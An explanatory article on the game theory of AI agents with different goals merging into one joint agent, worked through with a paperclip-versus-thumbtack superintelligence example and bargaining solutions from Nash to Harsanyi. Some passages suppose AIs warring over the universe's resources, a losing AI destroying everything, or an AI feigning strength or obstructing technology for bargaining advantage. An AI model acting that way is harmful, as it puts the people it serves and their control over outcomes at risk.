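# How AI agents with different goals could merge into one, and how they would bargain over the terms

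## What it means for AI agents to merge

A merger, in the theory of AI agents, is an arrangement in which two or more agents with different goals hand their resources to one joint agent, which then acts on a combination of those goals. The proposal dates from a mailing-list post, Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), but the theory behind it is older and comes from economists who studied how people choose under risk and how they divide a gain. Nearly all the work on mergers is mathematical argument about idealised agents rather than observation of real systems. (Machine learning engineers use the phrase "model merging" for something else, the averaging of several neural networks' parameters into one network, which involves no agreement between agents about goals.)

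### Fight, divide, trade or merge

The usual example comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, which the AI Alignment Forum's entry on *Values handshakes* quotes at length. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. The two AIs meet somewhere in the middle, where any metal used for paperclips can't be used for thumbtacks. They can fight over the metal, divide it, trade, or build a joint agent that makes both products.

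In theory, fighting is a bad choice. Alexander lists the risk of total defeat, the resources that go into weapons instead of paperclips, the danger that a third party defeats the weakened winner, and whatever a losing superintelligence might do to thwart its conqueror, up to destroying the universe. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), a study of why states go to war, puts the core of the argument in a formula. If one side wins the whole prize with probability p and the war destroys a fraction d of it, that side can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and the other (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful deal has an extra d to divide. If the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of the metal, the AIs can expect 48% and 32% of it. Any peaceful division that gives the paperclip AI between 48% and 68% leaves both at least as well off as war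 would.

States still fight, partly because they do not know p. Powell explains that when a side is unsure of its rival's strength, a generous offer is safer but gives up more if the rival accepts it, so the best offer usually carries some risk of war. Alexander's story removes this problem by assuming that both superintelligences can predict who would win. That is a strong assumption, because each would gain by seeming stronger than it is.

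Dividing the metal avoids the war but can waste resources. Suppose there are two deposits. The first would yield 2 million paperclips or 1 million thumbtacks, and the second would yield 1 million paperclips or 2 million thumbtacks. If the AIs split each deposit in half, each AI gets 1.5 million of the objects it wants. If they use all of the first deposit for paperclips and all of the second for thumbtacks, each gets 2 million. A well-informed treaty could assign two deposits correctly from the start, but with billions of deposits and changing technology, the parties would have to keep amending it, which amounts to trading.

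Agents that divide resources also need a way to enforce the division. Powell points out that states may prefer war to a peace that requires permanent spending on deterrence, if the long-run cost of arms exceeds the expected cost of removing the threat. One way to avoid this problem is to have a third party enforce the division. A reader's comment on the fictional scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes a treaty-enforcing AI, Consensus-1, that uses a robotic police force to stop one rival AI from using more than 25% of the resources in space and another from using more than 50%. The rivals keep their own goals and shares, so the arrangement stops short of a merger.

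Trade would put the deposits to their best uses, but Dai lists the costs of bargaining, of enforcing contracts, and of deals that never happen because one side knows something the other does not. The parties would bear these costs for as long as they traded. Companies sometimes merge to escape them, but a merged company takes on agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own ends instead of the owners'. A joint agent built to pursue the agreed goals would have no managers or staff with separate ends. Its founders would need to check it only once, while building it, so a great deal would depend on that check.

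AIs may also gain from merging simply by becoming larger. Rohin Shah, summarising Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), explains that the cost of coordinating human employees grows faster than their number, which eventually limits a company's size. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, could lift that limit if its many parts worked for the same goals. Alexander notes that the merged AIs would also act as one against a third party.

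A merged agent has one goal and also controls all the choices at once, so two agents that adopt the same goal but keep choosing separately have not quite merged. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a small example in which two agents maximise one shared utility function, each picks 0 or 1, and each gives the best reply to the other's pick. They may both settle on 1, the best outcome, but they may also get stuck on 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 for both, so the pair fails the paper's formal test for a collective agent, though a variant of the example passes.

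Alexander's AIs agree that the odds of victory are 60 to 40, so they build an agent that makes paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". The ratio could refer to tonnes of metal, numbers of objects, or how much each AI cares about the result, though the last would require a way to measure caring.

### Utility, expected utility and the four axioms

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a risky option is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

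The utility numbers come from the agent's choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking alone does not show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and vary the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and the traveller is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is 0.75, the same as the lottery's expected utility (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

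John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which agents one can describe in this way. Their theorem requires the agent's preferences to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
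- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok must also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

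An agent whose preferences satisfy all four is called coherent. The theorem proves that an agent is coherent exactly when its preferences match the expected value of some utility function. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected values, as long as it chooses as if it did.

The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent without it will swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money for A, ending up where it started but poorer. Independence is more contentious. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice becomes $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. Independence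 rules out this switch because, in each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under both options. No utility function fits both preferences, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the people who hold them do not seem irrational. The axiom is also open to question for a joint agent, because an agent that must serve two parties may have reasons to violate it that neither party has alone.

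### Why one agent's units do not convert into another's

An agent's preferences determine its utility function except for the scale and zero point. Nash (1950) notes in *The Bargaining Problem* that if u describes the agent, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. The traveller's scale could just as well run from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, with Bangkok at 4. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise measure the same temperatures with different scales and zero points.

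This freedom doesn't matter for a single agent, because every version of the scale leads to the same choices. But it leaves no basis for comparing two agents. Two travellers may share the whole ranking and the same 3/4, and so make the same choices between lotteries, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

The paperclip AI's utility might be the number of paperclips, and the thumbtack AI's the number of thumbtacks in thousands. Both are valid ways to describe the AIs' preferences, but a joint agent that simply added the two figures would value one paperclip as much as a thousand thumbtacks. If the joint agent is to maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, as in Dai's proposal, somebody has to choose the weight that multiplies each utility. One could rescale both utilities to run from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the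 best, but that is also a choice, and it favours one side or the other depending on which outcomes are included. The parties' preferences do not determine the weights, so the parties have to negotiate them.

### The frontier and the disagreement point

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. In Nash's barter example, Bill and Jack have goods that include a book and a pen. Bill owns the book, which is worth 2 to him and 4 to Jack. Jack owns the pen, which is worth 1 to him and 10 to Bill. Any deal that leaves both items with their owners is not Pareto optimal, because swapping them would gain Bill 8 and Jack 3. The Pareto frontier is the set of all combinations of expected utilities that Pareto optimal outcomes give the parties.

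A graph can show the frontier for two AIs and one stock of metal, with the paperclip AI's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the thumbtack AI's on the vertical. Each AI's utility is scaled so that all the metal counts as 1 and none of it as 0. If each AI values every extra tonne as much as the last, the possible outcomes fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). At points inside the triangle, the AIs waste some of the metal. The frontier is the sloping edge, where one AI can gain only what the other loses.

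The disagreement point gives the payoff each party expects if they make no deal. If the alternative to a deal is the war described above, this point is (0.48, 0.32), inside the triangle. Individual rationality is the condition that no party accepts less than its disagreement payoff, and it limits the frontier to the segment between (0.48, 0.52) and (0.68, 0.32). Individual rationality and Pareto optimality are separate conditions, as Roth (1977) remarks in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*. Giving all the metal to the paperclip AI is Pareto optimal, but the thumbtack AI would rather fight. A treaty that gave the paperclip AI 50% and the thumbtack AI 40% and threw away the rest would give both more than war would, but it would not be Pareto optimal.

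How much a merger is worth depends on where the disagreement point lies. Suppose the two AIs could instead split the metal evenly, without wasting any, and trust the split to last. The disagreement point would then be (0.5, 0.5), which is already on the frontier, so a joint agent could not make both better off. With a single resource and steady returns, all the gains from a merger come from avoiding the waste that would occur without it.

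In other cases, the frontier bends outward. If utility grows only with the square root of an AI's share, the frontier is a quarter circle, and an even split is worth about 0.71 to each, against 0.5 for a coin toss over the whole stock. Matching each of the two deposits to its best use has a similar effect, giving both AIs 0.67 on the same scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example with two human factions, one that wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals and one that wants to preserve nature. An all-or-nothing contest at even odds is worth 50 to each. A compromise that removes mainly the animals the preservers care least about might be worth 60 to each, with certainty. The figures are invented, but the gain depends on a fairly general condition, that the parties' values differ without being exact opposites.

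Nash assumes that the set of possible outcomes is convex, which means the frontier cannot bend inward. He can assume this because the AIs can agree to lotteries. An AI that could use only the entire stock could not share it, but it could agree to a lottery for it, and lotteries at different odds reach every point on the straight line between the two corners.

### Bargaining and enforcement

Many points on the frontier are better for both parties than the disagreement point, but the parties rank them in opposite orders. They face a bargaining problem in choosing a point and an enforcement problem in reaching it without either side cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states involves both problems, in that order. States can write an arms treaty in many ways, and they must first agree on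 one. They then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better in the short run by breaking the deal, though both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating.

States enforce treaties mainly by threatening to retaliate, and such threats fail when power shifts. An AI that expects to double its computing power next year cannot credibly promise to respect a division that it will then be strong enough to overturn, so its rival may prefer to attack now. Powell traces several kinds of war to such large, rapid shifts. A completed merger would remove this problem, because neither party would have separate forces to break the deal with. Each side would still have to make sure during the handover that the joint agent will pursue the agreed goals and that the other side has held nothing back.

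However, good enforcement can make the bargaining worse. In Fearon's model, when two sides expect to deal with each other for longer, cheating is easier to deter, but each side also gains more by holding out for better terms, because it will live with them for longer. A merger is about as durable as a deal can be. If the same logic holds for AIs, they would have strong reason to haggle over how much weight the joint agent gives to each one's goals, because any concession would be permanent.

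## How rational agents split a gain: bargaining theory from 1950 to 1982

For years, economists doubted that theory could predict which point on the frontier two bargainers would choose. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reports that most economists attributed the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability", and that even von Neumann and Morgenstern left it to psychology. In 1950, Nash instead asked how much each of two highly rational bargainers should expect to get if they were equally skilled and each fully knew the other's preferences. His answer depends only on the disagreement point and the set of expected utilities that the possible deals would give them. Who found the metal first, or who needs it more, matters only if it changes one of these two things.

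Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that such an answer can serve as a prediction of what bargainers will do or as advice to an arbitrator. In a merger, an outsider may want to predict the terms, and the AIs may want a rule they can apply instead of haggling.

### Nash's four axioms

Nash listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only one solution meets them all. In the modern wording there are four:

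- Pareto optimality: the parties choose a deal on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: a change in the units or zero point of a party's utility function does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose a certain deal, and some of the other deals become impossible, they still choose it.

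Nash defends the last axiom by arguing that two parties who consider a deal fair should be willing to promise not to consider some of the other options. Such a promise gives them no reason to change the deal.

The only rule that satisfies all four is to maximise the product (u₁ − q₁)(u₂ − q₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' expected utilities from the deal and q₁ and q₂ are their disagreement payoffs. Theorists call the result the Nash bargaining solution. In the earlier war example, the disagreement payoffs are 0.48 and 0.32, so the product is largest when each AI gains 0.1. The paperclip AI then gets 58% of the metal and the thumbtack AI gets 42%.

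The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product of gains in any bargaining problem. Scale invariance lets us set both disagreement payoffs to 0 and choose units in which this deal is worth 1 to each party. No deal's utilities can then add up to more than 2. If one deal's did, the parties could hold a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the (1, 1) deal, and the lottery's product would exceed the maximum of 1.

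We can now add imaginary deals whose utilities sum to at most 2 until the set is symmetric. In this larger set, (1, 1) is the only choice that satisfies both symmetry and Pareto optimality. The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by independence the parties choose it there too.

### Why the risk-averse party gets less

In the war example, the frontier is a straight line, and all the rules in this section give the same 58–42 split. They give different splits when the parties' utilities curve differently.

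Suppose the paperclip AI's utility is still its share x of the metal, but the thumbtack AI cares most about its first few thumbtacks and has utility √(1 − x). Without a deal, both get a utility of 0. Theorists call this kind of problem dividing a pie. Kıbrıs uses the same two functions for a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join.

Nash's rule maximises the product of the two utilities, x√(1 − x). At the maximum, √(1 − x) = x/(2√(1 − x)), so 2(1 − x) = x and x = 2/3. The paperclip AI gets two-thirds of the pie and a utility of 0.667. The thumbtack AI gets one-third and a utility of 0.577. The product is 0.385, compared with 0.354 for an even split.

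The thumbtack AI does worse because it is risk-averse. It would accept a quarter of the pie for certain instead of a coin toss for the whole, while the paperclip AI would insist on half. This weakens the thumbtack AI's position whenever hard bargaining might end in no deal.

Near an even split, the paperclip AI would accept a 2% risk of breakdown to gain another hundredth of the pie, raising its share from 0.50 to 0.51. The thumbtack AI would accept only a 1% risk to keep that hundredth, because losing it would lower its utility only from 0.707 to 0.700. The thumbtack AI therefore has more reason to give in. The two AIs are equally willing to take risks when the paperclip AI has two-thirds of the pie, where each would accept a risk of about 1.5% over the next hundredth. Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that the party less willing to risk a breakdown concedes, and Binmore and colleagues explain that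 this principle leads to the Nash solution.

Ozdaglar (2005), in *Lecture 15*, proves that if one party becomes more risk-averse, the other party's share grows or stays the same. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because changing the units doesn't make a curved utility function linear. If two AIs merged on Nash's terms, one that wants as much as possible of something would tend to get more resources than one that is nearly satisfied with a little.

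### Two rival rules

The most disputed axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the paperclip AI has machinery for only two-thirds of the metal. Nash's rule still gives it two-thirds, which is all it can use, while the thumbtack AI gets only a third of what it could use.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Nash's other three axioms and replaced independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, a party should not end up worse off when new deals become possible and the other party's best possible result stays the same. Nash's rule can violate this condition. Suppose two AIs can reach utilities of (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0) or (0, 1), or hold a lottery among these. Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75). A new technology then makes (1, 0.7) possible too. Whatever the first AI gets, the second could now have at least as much as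 before, but Nash's rule picks (1, 0.7), so the second AI's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. An AI that expected this would have reason to obstruct the technology.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from each party's ideal payoff, the most it could get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. It gives both parties the same fraction of the distance from disagreement to the ideal, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the technology example, both AIs rise from 0.75 to about 0.77. In the square-root pie, both ideals are 1, so x = √(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.618. The thumbtack AI now gets 38% of the pie instead of 33%, which is still less than half. Kıbrıs notes that risk aversion generally hurts a party under this rule too.

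The egalitarian solution, from *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977), gives both parties the same gain in utility over the disagreement point. In the square-root pie it also gives 0.618, because both ideals happen to be 1. No party loses under this solution when the set of possible deals grows, but it is not scale invariant. The table shows the paperclip AI's share of the pie in the original problem and after two changes.

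| Rule | Original pie | Paperclip AI can use at most 2/3 | Paperclip AI's utility numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.481 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.390 |

Doubling the paperclip AI's utility numbers cuts its egalitarian share by more than a third, so AIs that wanted to merge on egalitarian terms would first need to agree on an exchange rate between their utilities. Once they had, neither would lose from discoveries that gave the joint agent more options. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule needs no exchange rate, but it depends on the most each AI could get, so the AIs might argue about those maximums even though neither expects to reach its own. The thumbtack AI, for example, would raise its share from 38% to 52% by proving that the paperclip AI's machinery could use only two-thirds of the metal.

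The AIs could also disagree about which rule to use, since the paperclip AI does best under Nash's rule and the thumbtack AI does best under the others. Kıbrıs describes a game that van Damme devised in 1986 for such disputes. Each party names a rule. If the two rules lead to different deals, the parties rule out any deal that gives either of them more than the rule it named would, then apply both rules again to the remaining deals.

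Suppose the paperclip AI names Nash's rule and the thumbtack AI names Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Nash's rule keeps giving the paperclip AI 0.667, because losing the other deals doesn't change its result. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the paperclip AI 0.618 at first, then 0.644, then 0.656, approaching 0.667, so the thumbtack AI gains nothing from its choice. Van Damme proved that for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's.

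This supports Nash's rule only if the parties accept van Damme's procedure. A game Moulin published in 1984 leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. It begins with an auction for the right to make the first proposal, and Binmore and colleagues question whether this still counts as bargaining.

### Taking turns to make offers

Nash's axioms describe the deal but not the negotiation that leads to it, which Ariel Rubinstein modelled in 1982. In his model, two parties take turns proposing a split, and the party receiving the proposal accepts or rejects it. Each rejection delays the deal by one round, which multiplies its value to both parties by a discount factor d between 0 and 1. The negotiation can go on forever, and each party ignores any threat that the other would not want to carry out.

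Suppose first that both AIs value every tonne equally. Let s be the share that the AI making the offer can secure. If the other AI rejects the offer, it makes the next one and secures s a round later, which is worth ds to it now. The proposer therefore has to offer ds and keeps s = 1 − ds. Solving for s gives the proposer 1/(1 + d) and the other AI d/(1 + d), and they agree at once. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates that the proposer's share is 0.667 if d is 0.5, 0.526 if d is 0.9, and 0.5025 if d is 0.99.

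Rubinstein also proved that no other split is an equilibrium. In Shaked and Sutton's later version of the proof, M is the most a proposer could get in any equilibrium and m is the least. The other party never holds out for more than dM, so m is at least 1 − dM. The other party can also always secure dm by waiting, so M is at most 1 − dm. Together, these bounds imply that M − m is at most d(M − m). Since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

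The same reasoning works for the square-root pie. If the paperclip AI asks for a share x on its turns, the thumbtack AI will offer it dx on its own. The thumbtack AI accepts x if √(1 − x) is at least d√(1 − dx), so the paperclip AI can ask for at most x = (1 + d)/(1 + d + d²). This is 0.857 if d is 0.5, 0.701 if d is 0.9, and 0.670 if d is 0.99. If the thumbtack AI makes the first offer, the paperclip AI gets d times as much, or 0.429, 0.631 and 0.663. As delay matters less and d approaches 1, both shares approach 2/3, the Nash split.

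They meet there because the two proposals always have the same Nash product. Switching from the paperclip AI's proposal to the thumbtack AI's multiplies the paperclip AI's utility by d and divides the thumbtack AI's utility by d. The two proposals therefore lie on opposite sides of the point with the largest product, and both move toward it as d approaches 1.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares this model with one in which the parties don't mind delay but the talks may break down after any rejection. Both models approach a Nash solution, but the utilities reflect attitudes to risk in the breakdown model and, in the delay model, how a party weighs a larger share against a later deal. If the talks could not collapse, the thumbtack AI's dislike of risk would not reduce its share, though its impatience might.

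### Very fast bargainers

The discount factor depends on the time between offers. If two AIs discount the future at 5% a year and make one offer a second, d is less than two billionths below 1. The advantage of making the first offer is then less than a billionth of the pie, provided both value the pie steadily.

The more patient party gets a larger share even when offers follow each other almost instantly. For two parties with steady returns and discount rates r₁ and r₂, Ozdaglar shows that the first party's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂) as the gap between offers shrinks. If the paperclip AI discounts at 1% a year and the thumbtack AI at 3%, the paperclip AI's share approaches three-quarters. This split follows a weighted version of Nash's rule, which raises each party's gain to a power before multiplying and so gives up the symmetry axiom.

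A fixed cost per round has a harsher effect. Binmore and colleagues report in their survey that the party with the lower cost gets the whole gain if it makes the first offer, and all but its own cost for one round if it does not. A tiny difference in computing costs could then decide the terms of a merger.

Very fast bargaining can also leave the outcome open. Binmore and colleagues give the example of a dollar divisible only into whole cents. If d is above 0.99, every division of the dollar is a possible equilibrium, because a party loses less by waiting a round than by conceding a cent. They think this rarely matters for people, who tend to distinguish amounts of money more finely than short delays. AIs that make an offer every second and discount the future at 5% a year would need a pie with more than 600 million parts to avoid the problem. Metal could be divided that finely, and so could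 the weights into which the AIs would have to convert their deal, but whole planets could not.

With more than two parties, the split may not be unique even if the pie is perfectly divisible. In a three-player version by Shaked, any division can be an equilibrium if d is at least 1/2. The split becomes unique again if the players ignore everything that happened earlier in the talks, but that is a strong assumption to make about intelligent negotiators.

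### Known utilities, a fixed fallback and binding deals

Nash assumed that bargainers know each other's utility functions. If the other side didn't know the thumbtack AI's utility function, it could pretend to be indifferent to risk and claim half the pie. Economists studied this problem from the late 1970s.

The theory also needs a definite disagreement point. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply Nash's rule to a person unsure which moral theory is right, and they find no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. AIs planning a merger would have a real fallback, but its effect on the deal depends on how they might end up there. If the talks might collapse into war by accident, the war payoffs of 0.48 and 0.32 are the disagreement point, and the AIs split the metal 58–42. If war happens only when one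 of them chooses it, Binmore and colleagues' analysis of outside options applies. If the AIs are also equally patient and would get nothing from talking forever, they split the metal 50–50, because the paperclip AI would not give up 0.50 to fight for 0.48. Its military advantage would improve its share only if its war payoff were above 0.50. The parties may also be able to change the fallback before they talk, and Nash extended his theory in 1953 to let them choose their threats.

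Finally, these results assume that the deal is binding. In Rubinstein's game, acceptance ends the talks, and neither party can reopen them when its position improves. Merging AIs can rely on the results only if neither can later force the joint agent to change the terms.

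## Why the joint agent adds up weighted utilities: Harsanyi's theorem of 1955

Two AIs that have agreed on how to split their metal still have to build a joint agent, and it will face choices they never discussed. It may find more metal, or have to choose between a safe factory and a faster one that might explode. The AIs therefore need to give it a ranking of all possible outcomes and gambles. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under a few conditions, this ranking must order them by a weighted sum of the AIs' utilities.

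Harsanyi had in mind an observer who ranks policies on behalf of a society. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, lists other cases where the theorem might apply, including alien species that agree to pursue common goals and an AI that acts for a group of humans.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem has four conditions:

- Each party is coherent.
- The joint agent is coherent.
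- The parties and the joint agent all assign the same probabilities to events.
- Whenever every party is indifferent between two options, so is the joint agent.

Take any utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on that represent the parties, and any W that represents the joint agent. If the conditions hold, there are weights a₁, a₂ and so on, and a constant b, such that

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + b

The constant doesn't affect any choice, so only the weights matter. These conditions allow some weights to be negative. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates the theorem for artificial agents and deliberately allows negative weights, so that a joint agent can do the opposite of what a sociopath wants when nobody else cares. Parties to a merger would be unlikely to accept negative weights on their own goals. They can rule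 them out by requiring the joint agent to prefer A to B whenever at least one party does and no party prefers B. All the weights can then be positive, according to Pivato in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If each party also cares about something that leaves all the others indifferent, only one set of weights fits, apart from a common multiplier. Two AIs with identical goals don't meet this last condition, but how they divide the weight between them doesn't affect the joint agent's choices.

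The conditions about coherence and probabilities are more restrictive than they look. The theorem assumes that the joint agent is coherent and doesn't prove that it should be. It also doesn't hold when two parties differ in both their goals and their probabilities, as Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018).

Economists have argued for decades about whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare. Amartya Sen objected that a utility function of this kind shows which gambles a person would take, not how well off the person is. Mongin and Pivato add that cubing a person's expected utility leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, so preferences alone can't show which set of numbers truly measures welfare. AIs that want to merge can ignore this dispute, because they need a joint agent that makes the choices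 they agreed on, whatever the numbers measure.

### Why only a sum will do

Suppose the AIs build a joint agent whose utility for each outcome is the product of their own utilities, hoping that it will treat them evenly. It has three options: give all the metal to the paperclip AI (utilities of 1 and 0), give it all to the thumbtack AI (0 and 1), or adopt a slightly wasteful treaty that gives each of them 0.49. The products are 0, 0 and 0.24. If the joint agent is coherent, it values a coin toss between the two extremes at 0 and picks the treaty. But the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each AI, so both would have preferred it. (Nash's rule multiplies *expected* utilities and would pick the coin toss. However, an agent that ranked all lotteries in that way would violate the independence axiom.)

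*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the theorem to argue against giving an AI that acts for everyone an extra preference for equality, because the AI could then make a choice that every person thinks is worse than an available alternative. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to build an AI that pursues what people would want if they knew more.)

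The general proof starts with two lotteries that give each party the same expected utility. Every party is indifferent between them, so the joint agent must be too. The joint agent's expected utility therefore depends only on the parties' expected utilities.

If a coin toss decides between any two lotteries, each party's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities from the two, and so is the joint agent's. At other odds, the averages are weighted by the probabilities. The formula that calculates the joint agent's utility from the parties' utilities must therefore always turn averages into averages. It can only do this by multiplying each party's utility by a constant and adding up the results, which rules out products, squares and logarithms of the utilities.

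Hänni's version of the proof treats each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If the joint agent's list were not a weighted sum of the parties' lists plus a constant, we could shift a little probability between outcomes in a way that changed the joint agent's expected utility but none of the parties'. With the product rule, for example, we could move one percentage point of probability from each extreme to an even split worth 0.5 to each AI. Neither AI's expected utility would change, but the joint agent's would rise by 0.005.

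### Every efficient deal has weights

So a coherent joint agent must have weights. The AIs also need to know whether any weights fit the deal they have struck.

On the graph of the two AIs' expected utilities, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. A higher sum moves the line outward. The joint agent picks the point where the line last touches the set of possible deals.

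We can also start from a deal on the frontier and look for the line. The points that are better for both AIs fill the quadrant above and to the right of the deal, and none of them is possible. The set of possible deals and the quadrant are both convex, so some straight line through the deal has all the possible deals on one side and the quadrant on the other. The deal therefore maximises the weighted sum for that line. The line can't slope upward, or it would cut through the quadrant, so neither weight is negative.

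Exactly one line fits at each point where the frontier curves smoothly, but many fit at a corner. The efficient division in the earlier example of two deposits is a corner. If we scale each AI's utility so that all the metal is worth 1, any weights between one-third and two-thirds lead the joint agent to use each deposit for the purpose it suits best.

### From a bargain to a pair of weights

At the Nash bargaining solution, the weights follow from the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Call these gains g₁ and g₂. A small step along the frontier changes the parties' utilities by Δ₁ and Δ₂, and changes the product of the gains by about g₂Δ₁ + g₁Δ₂. If the frontier is smooth and the solution is not at one of its ends, this change must be zero, because the product is already at its maximum. Dividing by g₁g₂ gives

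Δ₁/g₁ + Δ₂/g₂ = 0

The left-hand side is the change in a weighted sum with weights 1/g₁ and 1/g₂. That sum is therefore also at its maximum, and each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain.

In the square-root pie, a share x for the paperclip AI gives the two AIs utilities of x and √(1 − x). Nash's rule gives x = 2/3, so the gains are 0.667 and 0.577. The weights are one over these gains, 1.5 and 1.73, or 0.46 and 0.54 when scaled to add up to 1. Maximising 0.46x + 0.54√(1 − x) leads to the same split, because the maximum is where √(1 − x) = 0.54/(2 × 0.46), which gives x = 2/3 with unrounded weights.

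The thumbtack AI gets only a third of the metal, even though it has the larger weight. With equal weights, it would get a quarter.

Weights are meaningful only if the parties also specify the units of utility. If the paperclip AI doubles its utility numbers, its gain doubles too, and the weights become 0.30 and 0.70. The joint agent then maximises 0.30 × 2x + 0.70√(1 − x), which again gives x = 2/3. If the paperclip AI doubled its numbers but the AIs kept the old weights, it would get 92% of the metal.

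### Do the weights do any work?

We had to know the Nash deal before we could calculate these weights, so they describe the deal without explaining how the AIs reached it. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that one can rescale the parties' utilities so that the Nash deal both maximises their sum and gives the parties equal gains. *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights* (Matveenko, 2011) notes that this leaves open where the weights come from.

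However, the joint agent needs some objective for the choices that follow, and the weights supply one. Pitis points out that the same weights apply in every situation, which can be better for the parties than bargaining again each time.

Suppose the AIs don't know whether there is half a unit of metal or one and a half units, and the odds are equal. A joint agent with weights of 0.46 and 0.54 gives the thumbtack AI a third of a unit in both cases and the rest to the paperclip AI, which bears all the risk but doesn't mind it. The paperclip AI's expected utility is 0.667 and the thumbtack AI's is 0.577, the same as when they knew there was one unit. If the joint agent instead applied Nash's rule after measuring the metal, it would always give two thirds to the paperclip AI and one third to the thumbtack AI. The paperclip AI's expected utility would still be 0.667, but the thumbtack AI's would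 fall to 0.558 because it dislikes risk.

The AIs must stick to the weights afterwards, though. If there is only half a unit, the paperclip AI gets a sixth of a unit and the thumbtack AI gets a third, so the paperclip AI would want to renegotiate.

### When the frontier is flat

In the war example, each AI values every tonne of metal equally, so the frontier is a straight line. If the paperclip AI gets a share x, the weighted sum is w₁x + w₂(1 − x). The joint agent makes only paperclips if w₁ is larger and only thumbtacks if w₂ is larger, even if the weights are 0.501 and 0.499. With equal weights, it is indifferent between all divisions.

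Nash's rule splits this metal 58–42, and each AI gains 0.1 over what it could expect from war. Because the gains are equal, the AIs' utilities get equal weights, and the joint agent is indifferent between 58–42 and any other division. It could give everything to the thumbtack AI, which the paperclip AI would have gone to war to prevent. Scott Alexander's AIs have the same problem if their "60-40 mix" refers to weights, because a joint agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would make no thumbtacks at all.

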